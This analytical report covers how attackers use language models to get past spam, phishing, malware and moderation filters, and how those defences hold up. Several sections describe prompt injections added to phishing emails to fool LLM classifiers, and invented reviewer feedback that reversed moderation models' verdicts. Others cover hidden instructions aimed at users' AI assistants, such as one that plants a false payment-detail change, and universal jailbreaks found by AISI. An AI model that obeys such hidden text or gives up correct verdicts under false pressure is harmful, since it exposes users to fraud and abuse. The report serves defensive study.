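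The damage from an injection also depends on what the model can do. David C recommends giving a model that reads a stranger's email no more power than one would give the stranger. A filter that can only return "phishing" or "safe" fits this advice fairly well, since a successful injection gets one message through. An injection could do much more harm if the model can also send mail or change payment details.

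Hasan and colleagues tested six kinds of injection by adding each to the 189 reworded phishing emails. The table shows how much of the phishing the models missed.

| Model | Reworded only | Reworded, with an injection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7% | 2.9% |
| Grok-3 | 0.0% | 1.6% |

For two of the three models, the injection seems to have backfired. Legitimate emails rarely contain instructions to a filter, so the added text may have been a better clue than anything else in the message.

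In another experiment, the researchers added one kind of injection to 1,000 phishing emails without rewording them. Grok-3 missed 12.3%, GPT-4o 4.2% and Claude 1.3%. The paper presents these as the attack's success rates, but they include emails that the models would have missed anyway. Grok-3 had misclassified 12% of the balanced collection without injections, so the attack may have had no effect on that model.

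These injections were short, blatant and the same for every email. Such crude attempts mostly failed against these models, but an attacker who can query the models could discard the versions that backfire and keep looking for one that works.

### Invented feedback from reviewers

Moderation systems often combine a language model with human reviewers. The model gives a first verdict, a reviewer agrees or objects, and the model reconsiders. This lets reviewers correct the model's mistakes, but it also creates another way to influence the verdict.

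Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, tested what happens when the reviewer's feedback is false. They used posts from two research collections that people had labelled as hateful or normal. After a model judged a post, they gave the model an invented objection arguing for the wrong label. Some objections only contradicted the verdict. Others proposed a different standard for what counts as hateful, gave a misleading explanation of the post, or did both.

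On one collection, the false feedback reversed 20.5% of correct "hateful" verdicts and 57.0% of correct "normal" ones. These are averages for two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-E4B, across the four kinds of objection. On the other collection, the rates were 13.9% and 67.3%.

The next table shows the share of posts in the first collection that each of five models judged correctly, before and after a reviewer's objection that combined a different standard with a misleading explanation. A model that ignored the objections would keep its original score, and one that always accepted them would score zero.

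| Model | Hateful posts, before | Hateful posts, after | Normal posts, before | Normal posts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.7% | 56.1% | 90.1% | 70.6% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 89.3% | 64.2% | 80.2% | 38.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.2% | 38.1% | 66.6% | 6.4% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 65.0% | 59.8% | 91.5% | 30.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7% | 0.3% | 72.8% | 8.2% |

Claude-4.5 had the highest overall accuracy before the false feedback, at 85.6%, but fell to 37.6% afterwards. A model's accuracy on ordinary posts is therefore a poor predictor of its resistance to false feedback. Larger models were not more resistant either. Among three versions of Qwen3.5, the largest was the most accurate before the false feedback and the least accurate after it, although the smallest withstood it mainly because it labelled almost everything hateful.

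Honest feedback raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the first collection from 76% to 97%, while false feedback of the same kind lowered it to 22%, so this model's final verdict depended mostly on the reviewer.

Someone who posts hate speech wants "hateful" verdicts changed to "normal". Most of the models were more vulnerable to the reverse change, which someone could use to silence an opponent.

Ordinary users cannot normally write to a moderation model as a reviewer, so these rates do not show how easily a hateful post could evade it. The attack needs a dishonest reviewer, a stolen staff account, or a system that passes users' reports and appeals to the model as if they came from staff. The last is the most worrying because anyone can file a report. A model might give less weight to a report labelled as coming from a user, but the experiment did not test this.

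Asking the models to judge the post without relying on the feedback recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 22% to 44%, and Gemma4-E4B's rose by about two percentage points. The feedback was still in the models' input. Operators could instead delete the feedback and resubmit the post, which should return the original verdict, but honest corrections would then have no effect either.

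Training worked much better. Lu and colleagues trained three small models on examples of such feedback. The models' accuracy after false objections rose to between 85% and 86% on the first collection, one to three points below their accuracy without objections. A model could achieve this by learning to disregard all reviewers, so an operator would also need to check that it still accepts honest corrections. The training and the test also used the same style of objection, and attackers could try others.

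### Text addressed to AI readers

Attackers have begun to hide text aimed at AI systems in real phishing emails and malware. Red Hot Cyber's *AI Phishing is here! ChatGPT, click here now to avoid losing access!* (August 2025) described a phishing campaign with hidden instructions meant to confuse the AI systems that security teams use to classify and filter threats. The email looked to the recipient like an ordinary notice about an expiring login.

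A later campaign targeted the recipient's own AI assistant. Barracuda, an email security company, found emails that carried a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden instructions for the assistant. Arntz (2026) writes in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* that the instructions could lead an assistant to describe the email as legitimate or urgent when it summarised the inbox. Someone who had ignored the email might then open it because they trust the assistant. In another example, the hidden text was meant to add a false task to the summary to change a supplier's payment details, so that an employee would send money to the attacker.

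Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the email Barracuda analysed came from a public-sector domain and already had a trusted spam score, which helped it pass filters that rely on reputation. The password also kept conventional scanners from reading the attachment. The injection did not help these emails reach the inbox, but once they were delivered, the hidden text could make the message more persuasive. If a company uses the same kind of model to filter mail and to summarise it, hidden text could do both.

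Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and neither account gives a figure for how often assistants followed the instructions. The effect varies between products because some remove hidden text before passing the email to the model. Mascellino lists removing hidden text among Barracuda's recommended defences, along with human approval for payments and changes to suppliers' details. Human approval is more dependable because it still works when the model has been fooled, provided the person checks the request against something other than the assistant's summary.

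The malware FRUITSHELL, which gives an attacker remote control of a computer, carries text meant to mislead AI-based security tools. Google Threat Intelligence Group gives no success rate for this text. The program is publicly available and the text does not change, so a signature could match it. The text also does not affect behavioural analysis, which can still detect the connection to the attacker's server.

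### Filters that guard chatbots

AI companies train chatbots to refuse harmful requests and also use filters to block harmful material. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests these safeguards by having experts look for a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many forbidden requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, stated that its experts had found one for every system tested, but some systems now took much longer to defeat. For two models released six months apart, the time needed to get answers about biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. Companies defend that subject unusually well. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher, reported that one model took about five hours to defeat on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK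 cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts later found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version. In general, defences that developers have tested only on fixed attacks do worse against attacks that adapt to them. Criminals can also avoid these filters by running an open-weight model, since they can switch off any separate filter.

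## What evasion costs and whether more abuse gets through

An attacker who runs an open-weight model can produce new wording for little more than the cost of electricity and hardware. But the attacker has other expenses, and a message that passes a filter earns nothing unless someone responds to it. The amount of abuse that cheap text adds therefore depends on those other expenses and on how much each success is worth.

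### The attacker's profit per message

The expected profit from sending one message is

profit = *q* · *s* · *v* − (*g* + *d* + *a*/*n*)

The first part is income, where *q* is the chance that the message passes the filter, *s* is the chance that it succeeds once delivered, and *v* is the value of a success. The second part is cost, where *g* is the cost of writing the variant, *d* is the cost of sending it, and *a* is the cost of an account, spread over the *n* messages the account sends before the provider blocks it. A higher evasion rate raises *q*.

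The next table uses invented numbers. An account costs $5 and sends 100 messages before the provider blocks it, so each message costs $0.05, plus a negligible amount for sending. One message in 20 passes the filter, and one in 100 of those succeeds and brings in $200, so the expected income is $0.10 per message sent.

| Per message | Person writes | Model writes | Model writes, provider blocks accounts twice as fast |
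|---|---|---|---|
| Writing (*g*) | $0.10 | $0.001 | $0.001 |
| Account (*a*/*n*) | $0.05 | $0.05 | $0.10 |
| Total cost | $0.15 | $0.051 | $0.101 |
| Expected income (*qsv*) | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Profit | −$0.05 | $0.049 | −$0.001 |

Writing the messages becomes a hundred times cheaper, but the total cost falls only to about a third because the accounts cost the same. In this example, that turns the attacker's loss into a profit. If the provider then blocks accounts after 50 messages instead of 100, the attacker loses about half of the saving and roughly breaks even. Blocking them after 33 messages would eliminate the saving.

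Text is now so cheap that making it free would lower the attacker's total cost by only another 2%. Doubling the share of messages that pass the filter, from 5% to 10%, would add $0.10 of income per message, slightly more than the whole saving on writing. A model is therefore worth at least as much to this attacker for getting past the filter as for writing cheaply, provided that the rewording doesn't make the message less effective.

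In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) use a similar model for break-ins. They multiply the profit per victim by the number of victims and subtract the one-off cost of developing the attack. Spammers also have one-off costs, such as a $5,000 phishing kit, which adds half a cent per message if the buyer sends a million messages but 50 cents if they send 10,000. Carlini and colleagues also point out that attackers can tolerate an unreliable model, because if its mistakes make 10% of attempts fail, the attackers lose only about 10% of the income.

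### What generated text costs

In early 2023, a personalised scam email cost about $0.0064 to generate with one of OpenAI's models, or $0.016 by a higher estimate. Estimates for a person to write one ranged from $0.10, based on call-centre wages, to $0.45. By these estimates, the model was at least six times cheaper, and model prices have fallen a lot since.

Companies charge for models by the token, a fragment of a word. The 2023 estimate implies an email of about 320 tokens. The table shows what an email of that length, plus 500 tokens of instructions, would cost at September 2026 prices. The prices come from OpenAI's *Pricing* and TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026).

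| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | A million emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | $0.05 | $0.40 | $153 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | 1 yuan | 4 yuan | 1,780 yuan (roughly $250) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $1.20 | $484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $21,000 |

At GPT-5 nano's price, generating the text of the email costs a fiftieth of what it did in early 2023. The actual cost could be higher, because many models generate reasoning before they answer and customers pay for that text too. It could also be lower, because OpenAI charges half as much for requests that don't need an immediate response. The calculation assumes that the model will write the email, but models with stronger safeguards often won't.

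Rewriting text to get past a filter costs little. In a laboratory test, a language model reworded spam for 0.17 cents an email, and SpamAssassin let through up to 73.7% of the reworded emails. It let through at most 0.4% when a program had only replaced words using a dictionary.

Even repeated rewriting is cheap. The attacker in EvoHarmBench revised posts over 12 rounds, and 12 versions of a short email would cost about $0.002 at GPT-5 nano's price. But each round also needs a verdict from the filter. An attacker who gets verdicts by submitting material to a live service uses up accounts, because the provider can block an account after repeated rejections. A persistent attacker therefore spends more on accounts than on text.

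### Getting access to the models

The companies that run models can also close attackers' accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that attackers had begun to get around account closures on an industrial scale. One hacking group linked to China tried to use software that automatically opens premium accounts and immediately cancels them. Another pooled accounts for Google's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and shared the cost. Such tools can also let someone resell access without permission, and they hide each user's requests among everyone else's.

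Google gives no prices for resold access. Free trials save attackers very little on short emails, since a million emails cost less than $500 to generate on the cheaper models. The trials save more on a top model such as GPT-6 Astra, or on agents that work for hours. Many attackers probably value the anonymity more, because if the developer bans one account, the rest of the pool keeps working.

A model's developer is thus in much the same position as a mail provider. Attackers spread the cost of each model account over the requests they make before it is banned, so faster bans raise the cost per request. Faster bans do little against spam, because a free open-weight model can write it, but they have more effect on work that requires the best models. But both groups in Google's examples were state-linked hackers, who may care much less about cost than spammers do.

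### How thin spam's margins were

The best measurement of what spam earns is much older than ChatGPT. For *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its messages to lead to harmless copies of the advertised websites. The copies accepted no payments, so the researchers counted a visit to the purchase page as a sale.

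Over 26 days, computers in the Storm botnet received instructions to send almost 350 million messages advertising an online pharmacy. About 10,500 people visited the site, and 28 reached the purchase page. Their purchases would have totaled $2,731.88, or about $7.90 per million messages.

Sending spam through someone else's network cost around $80 per million messages at the time, ten times as much as the messages earned. The spammers probably also had to give the pharmacy about half the income. Kanich and colleagues concluded that the campaign made sense only if Storm's owners were sending the spam themselves and paid little more than the wages of two or three programmers. The researchers had observed about 1.5% of the network and estimated that the whole network could generate $3.5 million in sales a year, of which the spammers would keep perhaps $1.75 million.

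Generating a different text for every message would have made this business unprofitable. Even at GPT-5 nano's price, a million separate emails would cost nearly 20 times what a million pharmacy messages earned. A spammer with such margins would have to send each version to many people, and a filter could then recognise the repeated text. Someone who rented the network would have lost money even if better evasion had doubled the number of messages reaching inboxes. At the same response rate, the income would have been about $16 per million messages sent, and sending them cost $80.

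Storm's computers also quickly became less useful for sending spam. Of the 40,864 that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on a large blocklist of spam senders, most before the researchers saw them receive any orders. Half of those listed later were added within an hour and a half. Many mail providers used such lists, and better wording does not help spammers evade them.

Kanich and colleagues strongly warn against applying their response rates to other campaigns. A stolen company account can be worth far more than an order for pills, so a phisher can afford costs that would have bankrupted a pharmacy spammer.

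### Where cheap text pays

A model is more useful for targeted phishing than for bulk advertising. In the university experiment by Czybik and colleagues, 4,010 personalised emails cost about $120, or about 3 cents each. Web searches cost $20, and renting a graphics processor for 50 hours cost about $100. People needed nearly 12 hours to write 100 such emails by hand, which comes to about $2.40 each at an assumed wage of $20 an hour.

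The hand-written emails had a higher click rate, 24.2%, but only 99 people received one. The next table compares the cost per click for the three kinds of email. The last column adds $0.05 per message for accounts, the invented figure from the earlier example.

| Email | Cost of writing | Click rate | Cost per click, writing only | Cost per click, with accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same text for everyone | Close to $0 | 3.9% | Close to $0 | $1.28 |
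| Personalised by a model | $0.03 | 10.0% | $0.30 | $0.80 |
| Personalised by a person | $2.40 | 24.2% | $9.92 | $10.12 |

If sending is free, an attacker pays least per click by sending everyone the same text. Once accounts and sending cost more than about two cents a message, personalising with a model becomes cheaper per click, because the attacker needs fewer messages to get each click. Making accounts more expensive could therefore reduce the volume of phishing but also push attackers towards better-targeted messages.

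The click rates don't account for filtering, because the university had put the sending server on its list of trusted senders. When Czybik and colleagues ran their attacks through the commercial filter the university uses, it flagged only one of 3,949 emails, but it had little to detect apart from the wording. The emails came from the server of a phishing-training service and linked to a harmless page, so neither was likely to have a history of abuse. Czybik and colleagues add that the filter could have used the sender names to recognise the campaign once it was under way.

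Models can also save work after the email has arrived. Many scams need days or weeks of correspondence, which limits how many victims one person can handle. Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, argued that experiments on the first email miss the real risk. With a model writing the replies, one scammer could run hundreds or thousands of cons at once. The scammer would then earn more even if the filter let through no more emails than before.

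Carlini and colleagues tested another way to make a success more valuable. They had language models search half a million Enron emails for passwords, card numbers and personal secrets. Searching the whole collection cost between $60 and $100 with the cheaper models and $1.50 with conventional software. But a model found over 600 passwords, about twice as many as the software, and more than 95% of the passwords it reported were genuine. The researchers estimated that the extra expense was worthwhile if a password was worth more than $0.40.

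In 2025 Carlini and colleagues considered some of their attacks too expensive to use widely. Reading text with GPT-5 nano now costs a third as much as with GPT-4o-mini, one of the models in their price comparison, and the phishing service EvilTokens has sold a similar function to criminals. If such tools help criminals earn more from each stolen mailbox, they can afford more attempts, and more phishing will reach people even if filters catch the same share as before.

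### How much spam models write

Criminals use language models to write email. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports a study by the company and researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago. They ran detectors of machine-written text on spam and malicious email sent between February 2022 and April 2025. They assumed that people wrote all the email sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they could measure the detectors' false positive rate by counting how many of those older emails were flagged.

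By April 2025, language models had written about 51% of the spam but only 14% of the emails used for business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose as someone the victim trusts and ask for a payment. The researchers consider these estimates conservative. The difference fits the economics, since the prospect of one large transfer can justify the time a fraudster spends writing an email by hand.

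Chen and colleagues cite a much higher estimate, from a 2025 report by the security company KnowBe4, that 82% of phishing emails made some use of language models. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because they cover different kinds of email and "some use" can include much less than writing the whole text.

Neither figure shows whether models help spam get through. The Barracuda study's 51% covers only emails that the company's products detected. If model-written spam is harder to catch, it makes up a larger share of the spam that reaches inboxes. Suppose models wrote 51% of the spam a filter blocks. If the filter misses both kinds equally often, models also wrote 51% of the spam it misses. If it misses 1% of human-written spam and 5% of model-written spam, they wrote about 84%.

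A mail provider could make this comparison by running the same detector on the spam it blocks and on the spam that users report from their inboxes. A difference in the results would be better evidence of evasion than the 51%, though not proof, because criminals who use models may also have better accounts and newer domains.

The emails written by models were more formal and had fewer mistakes than the others, and some looked like reworded versions of one message. Barracuda thinks that attackers were testing which wording passed filters and attracted clicks. That is plausible, but attackers might also vary the text without measuring the results. The model-written emails were no more urgent than the others, which suggests that criminals mostly used AI to polish their writing and kept their old tactics.

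*AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) reports that Asaf Cidon, one of the Columbia researchers, is not worried by the 51% figure as long as AI-generated spam remains text. This is a reasonable reading of the study, which measures whether AI wrote the spam, not how much harm it did. But the data end in April 2025, and both models and criminal services have changed a great deal since then.

### Blocking rates and fraud losses

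Mail providers know better than anyone how much spam they block, but they publish little detail. Google's statement that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware would remain true if the share that got through rose ninefold, from 0.01% to 0.09%. Providers also have trouble counting what they miss because they rely mainly on users' reports, and a phishing email may never be reported if its recipient doesn't recognize it.

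Independent tests such as VBSpam do not rely on self-reported results, but a high catch rate in these tests may mean either that filters resist evasion or that few spammers try hard to evade them.

Fraud losses measure harm more directly. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) cites 193,407 complaints about phishing and spoofing to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2024, more than for any other type of crime. The reported losses came to just over $70 million, or about $360 a complaint. The true cost of phishing is certainly higher, since many victims never report it and the FBI counts business email compromise as a separate crime even though it may begin with a phishing email.

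More complete figures would still not isolate evasion. If criminals send *N* messages, the total loss *L* is roughly

*L* = *N* · *q* · *s* · *v*

Only *q* depends on the filter. Suppose criminals send 30% more messages, recipients fall for them 30% more often, and each success brings in 20% more. Losses then roughly double, although the filter is as good as before. Conversely, if banks stop more fraudulent transfers, losses may stay level while more phishing reaches inboxes. A rise in reported losses in 2025 or 2026 therefore can't by itself show that filters have got worse.

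*Toward Risk Thresholds* recommends establishing how common phishing was before and after generative AI became popular. This comparison would show when attacks increased, but not whether language models caused the increase, because phishing kits, payment methods and the trade in stolen accounts changed over the same years. Researchers would need to compare similar attackers with and without models, or at least know how many messages each group sent and how many the filters blocked.

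The growth of device-code phishing shows why the number of attempts matters. Axios reports that criminals achieved this growth even though they generally lack the money and computing power for the most advanced AI. Kyle Hanslovan, the head of Huntress, attributes it partly to automation of the whole operation, which lets people with little technical skill commit this kind of crime.

### Influence campaigns

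Influence campaigns try to change opinions, so their success is harder to measure than that of a theft. Language models suit these campaigns because much of the work used to be writing in bulk.

In its May 2026 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group described operators from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia who used AI to research, write and translate political material. Google had not found the material they made with Google's tools in circulation, and it judged that none of these attempts had created "breakthrough capabilities" for such campaigns. The operators did seem to have improved at building software to support their work.

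The same report describes a more visible use of AI in a pro-Russian campaign called Operation Overload. Its operators added a false message to real news footage of a journalist, probably using a clone of the journalist's voice. The campaign had long made fake videos that used the names of well-known media, so AI improved an existing tactic.

Google's judgement is useful because its analysts see both the requests to its model and much of what appears online. But they could miss material that blends in well. The report gives no audience figures, so it is better evidence that AI had not transformed these campaigns than that AI had no effect on them.

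OpenAI saw more mixed results. The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the company banned accounts behind two campaigns in October. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. They also posted AI-written comments on social media, which appeared to draw little attention.

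The Russian operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. They also ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. Some of the campaign's claims spread far enough that officials denied them.

Both campaigns used ChatGPT, so access to a capable model does not explain why some material spread further. The Russian operators had a real organisation with local staff, and a leaked document gives journalists and politicians something to react to, while a comment from an unknown account gives them almost nothing. Even if no filter removes the comment, it has no effect if nobody reads it.

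These cases are a poor basis for estimating an average, because OpenAI can describe only the campaigns it found. An official denial shows that a claim circulated but doesn't show that people believed it. Still, both companies' accounts suggest that these operators had more trouble finding an audience than producing text.

### Why laboratory results look so much larger

In the laboratory, rewriting got 88% of malicious scripts past Unit 42's classifier and most hateful posts past several moderation services. No field measurement shows a comparable rise in abuse. This is partly because a laboratory test usually covers one check, while a working service has several.

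How much this matters depends on the overlap between the checks. Let *t* be the share of abuse that the text check catches among the items that get past all the other checks, and let *e* be the evasion rate against the text check. If rewriting changes nothing else, the amount of abuse that gets through grows by a factor of

1 + *e* · *t* / (1 − *t*)

With an evasion rate of 88%, the result could be anything from a slight increase to a flood:

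| Share caught only by the text check (*t*) | Growth in abuse that gets through |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 1.9 times |
| 90% | 8.9 times |

Having several checks therefore does not rule out a large increase. Checks help most when they catch the same items for different reasons, such as a phishing email with both suspicious wording and a known bad link. Hateful posts often have no link to block, so *t* is probably higher for them than for spam, and the laboratory results on moderation may be closer to what happens in practice.

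The operator of a mail filter could measure *t* by running the filter on stored spam with and without its text checks, much as SpamAssassin's developers did with its network rules.

Laboratory attackers also pay nothing for accounts. The word-swapping attack on moderation services used hundreds of queries per post, which a researcher can run overnight. For someone who has to send each query from an account that might be blocked, one post may not be worth the risk. Attackers can avoid this by practising on a filter of their own, but what evades that filter must then also evade the real one. In the Android experiment, the evasion rate fell by nearly half when attacks were transferred to a different filter.

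Laboratory studies also often compare rewritten material with the unaltered version, but experienced criminals were disguising their material before language models. In the Android malware experiment, random changes alone got most of the malware past the detectors, and a plain email from a hijacked business account needs no rewriting. For these attackers, a model may add only a few percentage points to an already high success rate. It offers more to beginners, whose success rates were low, but they still need accounts and a way to collect the money.

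Most experiments attack a filter that stays the same, whereas mail providers and antivirus companies update theirs constantly. An annual figure from real-world use averages the days when a new disguise worked with the weeks after defenders learned to recognise it, so evasion could cause serious harm for a few days and barely affect the figure for the year.

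## Which safeguards keep working when rewriting is cheap

Updating a filter can defeat one disguise, but a language model can produce another for a fraction of a cent. A safeguard keeps working longer if getting past it takes something a model cannot write, such as a five-year-old account or another person's passport. The table lists the main safeguards by how much an attacker has to spend to get past them, from least to most. Nobody has compared all these costs on one scale, so the order is a rough judgement, and a cheap supply of stolen accounts would change it.

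| Safeguard | What the attacker has to spend | Usual way round it | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text filter without updates | A fraction of a cent per rewrite | Rewording | More errors as language changes |
| Text filter with regular retraining | New rewrites and tests after each update | A kind of change missing from the training | Verdicts that shift without warning |
| Limits on verdicts | More accounts, or a substitute filter | Spreading tests over many accounts | Fewer explanations |
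| Sender authentication | A domain | Registering one, or hijacking a mailbox | Lost mail from badly configured senders |
| Account age and history | Months of waiting, or the price of an old account | Stolen accounts | Suspicion of newcomers |
| Behavioural analysis | Slower or smaller abuse | Imitating ordinary use | Monitoring |
| Device attestation | Genuine devices | Racks of real phones | Exclusion of some devices |
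| Payment and identity checks | Traceable money or someone's papers | Stolen cards and identities | Loss of privacy, exclusion |
| Phishing-resistant login | A different kind of attack | Tricking the user into granting access | Lost keys and difficult recovery |
| Personhood credentials | One person's cooperation per account | Renting credentials | Dependence on whoever issues them |

### How fast filters age

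A filter usually becomes less accurate as the material it sees grows less like the material it was trained on. Researchers call this change concept drift and measure its effect by training a filter on old data and testing it on newer data.

*EMBER2024* (2025), which introduced the updated malware collection, tested a classifier on files that first appeared one to 12 weeks after those it was trained on. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) followed a static classifier for Windows programs over a year. *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift* (Fernando and Komninos, 2026) trained a classifier on web addresses from 2016 and tested it on later ones. The table also includes the Android detectors that McFadden and colleagues attacked.

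| Study | Material | Time since training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EMBER2024* | Programs and PDF files | 1 to 12 weeks | AUROC of 0.997 |
| Saul and colleagues | Windows programs | 1 year | F1 fell from 0.975 to 0.91 |
| Fernando and Komninos | Phishing links | 3 years | Share caught fell from 86.3% to 56.2% |
| McFadden and colleagues | Android apps | 3 years | F1 was 0.80 in the first month and 0.27 over the whole period |

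So a malware classifier can stay accurate for about three months without retraining, and may be nearly useless after three years. Most of this decline had nothing to do with language models. The Windows programs, for example, date from 2019 and 2020, when people and older tools disguised malware. The figures are therefore a baseline, and easy rewriting could make filters lose accuracy faster.

The figures for phishing links probably overstate the effect of time. The classifier trained on 2016 data caught more of the 2021 links (65.9%) than of the 2019 ones, which a steady decline over time cannot explain. Each year's links came from a different collection, so differences between the collections may explain some of the drop. The classifier was also too inaccurate for real use from the start, with a false positive rate of 10.8% on links from its own training year.

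Hate speech classifiers also perform much worse on posts written long after their training data, according to two studies cited in *HALTT* (2026), which builds a historical dictionary of hateful terms. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), fraud detectors lost 24% to 30% of their F1 score over four periods. Fraud also became slightly rarer during that time, which lowers F1 even if a detector is as good as before.

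### When retraining keeps pace

Retraining works best when new abuse resembles the old. Fernando and Komninos's classifier caught 56.9% of the 2024 links when trained on 2016 data and 68.9% when trained on 2021 data, with about the same false positive rate. Retraining also raised the fraud detectors' F1 scores 6.4% to 9.5% above those of a detector that never changed, but their scores still fell from one period to the next.

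The result was worse for detectors of the domain names that some malware generates in bulk to contact its operators. *DRIFT* (2026) found that retraining these detectors every year brought short-lived improvements at best. Attackers can change the program that generates the names at any time, so a detector trained on last year's names may already be out of date.

Operators can retrain malware filters only when they detect a change in incoming files, instead of on a fixed schedule. In *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025), a system that did this needed about 40% fewer new models and lost less than 1% of accuracy on average. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) reports a similar result with two other ways of detecting change. These savings might shrink against an attacker who makes malware statistically similar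 to harmless files, because the system might then detect no change.

Retraining also needs correct labels, and the most evasive material gets them last. *EMBER2024* includes a set of malicious files that antivirus products missed when the files first appeared. The classifier's AUROC on these was 0.954, meaning it ranked a malicious file below a harmless one about 4.6% of the time, compared with 0.3% in the ordinary test. The files could be labelled only because antivirus companies eventually recognised them, and by then the files had probably done some of their harm.

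Training detectors on rewritten material helps, as Unit 42 found with malicious scripts. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* cites a study in which such training raised a phishing classifier's F1 score from 86.2% to 91.7%. However, Chen and colleagues found that a detector that catches one model's phishing may miss another's. A detector trained on variants from a single model may therefore learn mainly the patterns specific to that model.

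Training a detector to catch disguised content is also a different task from keeping it accurate over time. In *Hatevolution* (2025), hate speech classifiers trained on several rounds of deliberately difficult examples did worse across the years than one trained on a single round. McFadden and colleagues compared five ways of maintaining Android detectors over three years. The attacker in the last column had full access to the detector.

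| Maintenance | F1 over three years | Altered malware that evaded detection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 99.9% |
| Monthly retraining on new apps | 0.50 | 98.2% |
| One-off training on altered malware | 0.30 | 0.1% |
| One-off training on altered malware, then monthly retraining on new apps | 0.48 | 19.4% |
| Repeated retraining on both | 0.49 | 0.6% |

Ordinary retraining kept the detector current but gave almost no protection against deliberate evasion, and it weakened the protection from earlier training. Only repeated retraining on both ordinary and evasive material kept the detector current and resistant to evasion.

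The 0.6% is weak evidence of durability, though, because the attacker learned its method at the start and never changed it. In another experiment, McFadden and colleagues trained detectors against an attacker that could use only half of the available changes. That attacker succeeded 8.7% of the time, but its success rate rose to 91.3% when it gained the other half. Training on altered malware also lowered the detectors' average F1 score on unaltered apps in the first month from 0.80 to 0.75.

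Even good retraining is too slow for short campaigns. Suppose a phishing campaign sends disguised messages at a steady rate for six hours. Retraining the filter every month stops none of the extra messages that get through because of the disguise, while blocking the campaign's link after one hour stops five sixths of them. Microsoft also recommends a feature that removes delivered messages when new information shows that they were malicious, which helps if the recipient hasn't opened them yet.

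### Limiting what attackers learn

An attacker who cannot see a filter's verdicts has to guess. Operators can hide the score, delay the verdict, limit how many items an account may submit, or look for accounts that seem to be testing the filter.

Hiding a filter's score but still showing its verdict does little to prevent evasion. The Android attacker saw only verdicts and still got most of the malware through within 20 queries. After an average of only three queries per app, an attacker that adjusted to the verdicts overtook one that had prepared everything in private. A query limit would have to be very strict to remove the benefit of testing.

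Such limits work by making attackers use more accounts. Suppose an account costs $5, as in the earlier invented example, and yields three verdicts before the provider blocks it. The word-swapping attack on moderation services averaged 207 to 329 queries per post, depending on the service, so it would need 69 to 110 accounts per post, or $345 to $550. A language model that revises a post 12 times would need four accounts, or $20. Better models therefore weaken this safeguard by learning more from each verdict, but $20 is still thousands of times what the text costs.

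Operators can also look for attackers testing the filter. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed recording each account's queries and raising an alarm when many are suspiciously alike. The method relies on accounts being hard to create in bulk, for example because each requires a phone number or a valid credit card. It cannot detect an attack prepared offline on a substitute filter.

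*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out two weaknesses. An attacker with several accounts can divide the queries among them, and harmless queries can resemble each other, as successive images from a security camera do. It also describes a method that looks for accounts whose queries often fall close to the filter's threshold, but an attacker who can produce such queries is already close to getting one through.

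Linking similar queries across all accounts would reduce the first weakness but worsen the second. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how much such a defence can detect and shows that detection trades off against false positives. Language models probably make this trade-off harder. If every version of a message has new wording, the defence has to compare meanings, and thousands of honest people may send messages with similar meanings, such as comments on the same news story or complaints about late parcels.

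Mail providers have an additional problem, because they cannot hide from an attacker's own test account whether a message arrived.

### Reasons and appeals

People whose posts a filter wrongly removes need an explanation, but attackers can use the same explanation to learn what to change. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) largely favors explanation. Article 17, which Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces, requires a hosting service to give users a "clear and specific" reason when it removes or demotes a post, stops payments or suspends an account. The service must describe the facts behind the decision, say where applicable whether it used automated means, and explain how to appeal.

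The duty begins no later than the day the restriction takes effect. A service covered by the Act therefore can't reduce a post's visibility without telling its author, or wait a week to tell them in order to slow an attacker down. The Act makes an exception for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which covers typical spam. A network of fake accounts that spreads war propaganda is deceptive and prolific, but it usually isn't commercial, so the exception wouldn't apply.

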